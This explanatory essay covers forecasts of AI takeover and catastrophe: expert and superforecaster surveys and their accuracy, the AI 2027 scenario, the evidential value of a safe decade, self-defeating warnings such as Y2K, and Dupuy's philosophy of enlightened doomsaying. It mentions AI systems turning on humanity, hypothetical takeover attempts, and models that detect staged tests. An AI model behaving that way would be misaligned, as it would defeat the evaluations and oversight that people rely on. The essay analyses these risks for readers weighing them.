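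None of these questions is exactly about an AI takeover. Questions that count deaths leave out a takeover that everyone survives and include disasters in which people stay in charge. Members of the institute's panel mentioned engineered pathogens and a nuclear war that AI helped to escalate, as well as AI systems turning on humanity. AI Impacts' question comes closest, because it counts permanent disempowerment, but it combines that with extinction and sets no date.

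### Forecasting what AI will be able to do

Forecasts of AI's abilities mostly concern only the first of the three links, whether people will build systems able to take over.

The panel's answers show how far forecasts of AI capability can differ from forecasts of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. To qualify, a system would have to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If this happened, the median date was 2050. So the typical expert thinks such systems will probably exist this century but that a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity probably won't happen. Similarly, Carlsmith's estimate of the chance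 of catastrophe would less than double if people were certain to build dangerous systems.

Even capability forecasts need careful reading. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) points out that the institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030, then reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. One panelist might answer 23 percent because she is sure the panel will split, with 23 percent choosing "rapid", while another might do so because he sees a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that everybody agrees on it. Only the second answer is a probability of rapid progress. The criticism doesn't affect the figures in the table, because those questions asked how likely a catastrophe was, not how the panel would vote.

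### How well forecasters have done

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given an 8.6 percent probability of this happening by then, and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6 percent to the actual outcomes, and superforecasters 9.7 percent.

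The four results largely reflect a single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. As evidence that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction, they therefore count for less than four independent mistakes would. Both groups were too optimistic about other technologies, such as cheap hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

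More recent forecasts may also underestimate the pace of AI progress. In April and May 2026, the institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

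Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys have kept giving earlier dates. In 2016 they gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In the latest survey the date was 2042. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, which sounds much the same, the date was 2098. These dates can't be precise estimates if a change of wording shifts them by 56 years.

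The best-known forecast that erred in the other direction is "AI 2027", a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI systems automate AI research during 2027. The story then has two endings, one in which companies keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone, and another in which they slow down and people keep control.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, so what they had expected to take a year would take about 18 months. They judged most of the other predictions to be on track. That is a good result for a detailed scenario, even allowing for self-grading. But the grades cover only the early part of the scenario, before the systems become dangerous, so we can't use them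 to judge which ending is more realistic.

The group's forecasts have since changed only slightly. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) says that the expected dates had become a little earlier by August. The forecasts are still very uncertain. In January, Kokotajlo's 80 percent range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

### Why good forecasters of progress may be bad forecasters of doom

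The 2022 tournament gives no sign that people who predict AI progress well, whom we could identify and ask, are also good at predicting catastrophe. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so the most accurate forecasters were not especially worried or especially calm.

Anyone can forecast AI progress by extrapolating from past measurements. In the tournament, a simple formula that continued existing trends did better than individual forecasters. There is no such trend for AI takeovers, because none has happened. Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes about benchmarks every few months, but they will get no feedback on a forecast for 2100 during most of their careers.

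The two kinds of forecast also require different knowledge. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that a published AI researcher can specialize in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field. Predicting a takeover also requires judging how companies, armies and governments will behave under pressure.

With so little evidence, forecasts may reflect temperament. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to mood, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". He may have been half joking, but neither side has a record of successful forecasts of this kind.

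### What a safe decade would prove

Time will not settle the disagreement quickly. Hinton recently told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", though *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times) also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate it. The superforecasters' 0.88 percent by 2050 is roughly 0.4 percent per decade, and it covers a less extreme catastrophe. Ten safe years would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, because the chance of a safe decade is about 99.6 percent under that estimate and still 90 percent under the higher one.

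The first view gave a safe decade a probability of 0.9, and the second gave it 0.996. An observer should therefore multiply the odds of the first view against the second by

0.9 / 0.996 ≈ 0.90

Ten years without a catastrophe would barely help us choose between a forecast of 10 percent risk per decade and one of 0.4 percent, even though the first is 25 times higher. Someone who began by thinking the two forecasts equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of about 47 percent. If both risks stayed constant, it would take nearly 230 years without a catastrophe to bring the odds on the higher forecast down to 1 to 10.

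Events short of a catastrophe can show sooner which view is more likely to be right. Suppose the pessimist sees a 60 percent chance of a serious but unsuccessful takeover attempt within the decade, and the optimist sees a 10 percent chance. A decade without an attempt would multiply the odds of the pessimist's view by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. A decade with at least one would multiply them by 6.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage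 points by only one point.

When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, the groups' forecasts were much closer, at 40 and 30 percent. Many of the sceptics, then, doubted that people would keep AI safe forever, but they expected any severe harm to come much later, which would leave people more time to prevent it.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

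A forecast can also fail because people believed it. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that a public prediction becomes part of the situation it describes and can change the outcome. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that workers under capitalism would become steadily poorer. Merton argued that socialist preaching helped to spread trade unions, which slowed or stopped this process. In 1948 he named the opposite case the "self-fulfilling prophecy". For example, a false rumour that a sound bank is failing can ruin it by making customers rush to withdraw their money.

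The Year 2000 computer problem is the usual modern example of a warning that doesn't come true because people act on it. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would read "00" as 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent at least $300 billion finding and repairing the faults. When the date came, little went wrong. One exception was a hospital computer in Sheffield, which miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them a wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

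Many people decided afterwards that the Y2K danger had been a hoax. Their best evidence was that countries such as Italy had spent far less on repairs and also had few failures. Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries used software that manufacturers had already fixed for everyone. Both sides are probably partly right, because some of the money was wasted and the faults were real. Engineers knew the faults were real because they could set a computer's clock forward to 2000 and watch the program fail.

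If no AI takeover has happened by 2050, people will have the same argument about whether today's warnings were wrong or helped prevent one, with less evidence to settle it. No one can set an AI system's clock forward to see what it will do once it is able to take over. Staged tests are the nearest substitute, but models sometimes detect that they are being tested.

Published probabilities are also hard to interpret because forecasters try to allow for how people will respond. Some members of the institute's panel gave low estimates partly because they expected smaller disasters to provoke protective laws first. The median expert gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If politicians read a forecast of 5 percent and conclude that no laws are needed, they remove one of the reasons the forecast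 was low. A conditional forecast avoids this problem by giving the risk both with and without certain precautions.

False alarms do harm too, so we can't assume that exaggerating the danger is safer than understating it. An essay in New Humanist warns that frightened democracies may adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, then find it hard to give up those powers when the fear passes.

### Dupuy's fated catastrophe

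In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), roughly "For an enlightened doomsaying", the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argues that warnings usually fail because people often know a catastrophe is possible but don't believe it. As long as they see it as one possibility among many, they put off acting. He proposes that they treat the catastrophe as their fate, imagine looking back after it has happened, and ask what they should have done.

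Dupuy takes a parable from the German philosopher Günther Anders, in which nobody listens to Noah's warnings about the flood. Noah dresses in mourning, and when people ask who has died, he tells them that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that Noah's prediction will turn out false.

Dupuy also applies the idea to nuclear deterrence. He argues that a threat of retaliation isn't credible if a leader could choose not to carry it out, and that rival states are careful because they think nuclear war could happen whatever anyone intends.

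The obvious objection is that the proposal is incoherent. Precautions can't prevent a fated catastrophe, so if they work, the belief that moved people to act was false. Anyone who understands the plan knows this from the start, so it is hard to see how they could sincerely hold the belief.

Dupuy saw the difficulty. He answers that the catastrophe must keep a small weight in the future even when prevention succeeds, as an accident that could still happen. This removes the contradiction, but it also seems to remove what was distinctive about his proposal, because people already thought of the catastrophe as an ordinary risk that probably won't happen if they stay careful.

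The other worry is that belief in fate will paralyse people, as it seems to have discouraged senators from considering a pause. Dupuy isn't committed to the Idle Argument, because he doesn't mean that the catastrophe will come whatever anyone does, but many listeners will think he does. In 2000, the communication researchers Kim Witte and Mike Allen reviewed studies of frightening health campaigns and found that strong fear changed behaviour most when the message also convinced people they could do something effective. When it didn't, people tended to become defensive and avoid the subject.

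Noah could give the carpenter a way to act on his warning, by building an ark. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly tell people what to avoid when they say that everyone will die *if* anyone builds superintelligence. Their warning is as frightening as Dupuy's prophecy, but it can still be true if people listen. People may not need a prophecy to take precautions, since they fit smoke alarms without believing that their house will burn down. In The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, a columnist doubts that anyone can calculate the chance of extinction but still wants proof, before people rely on an AI system, that they can interrupt it.
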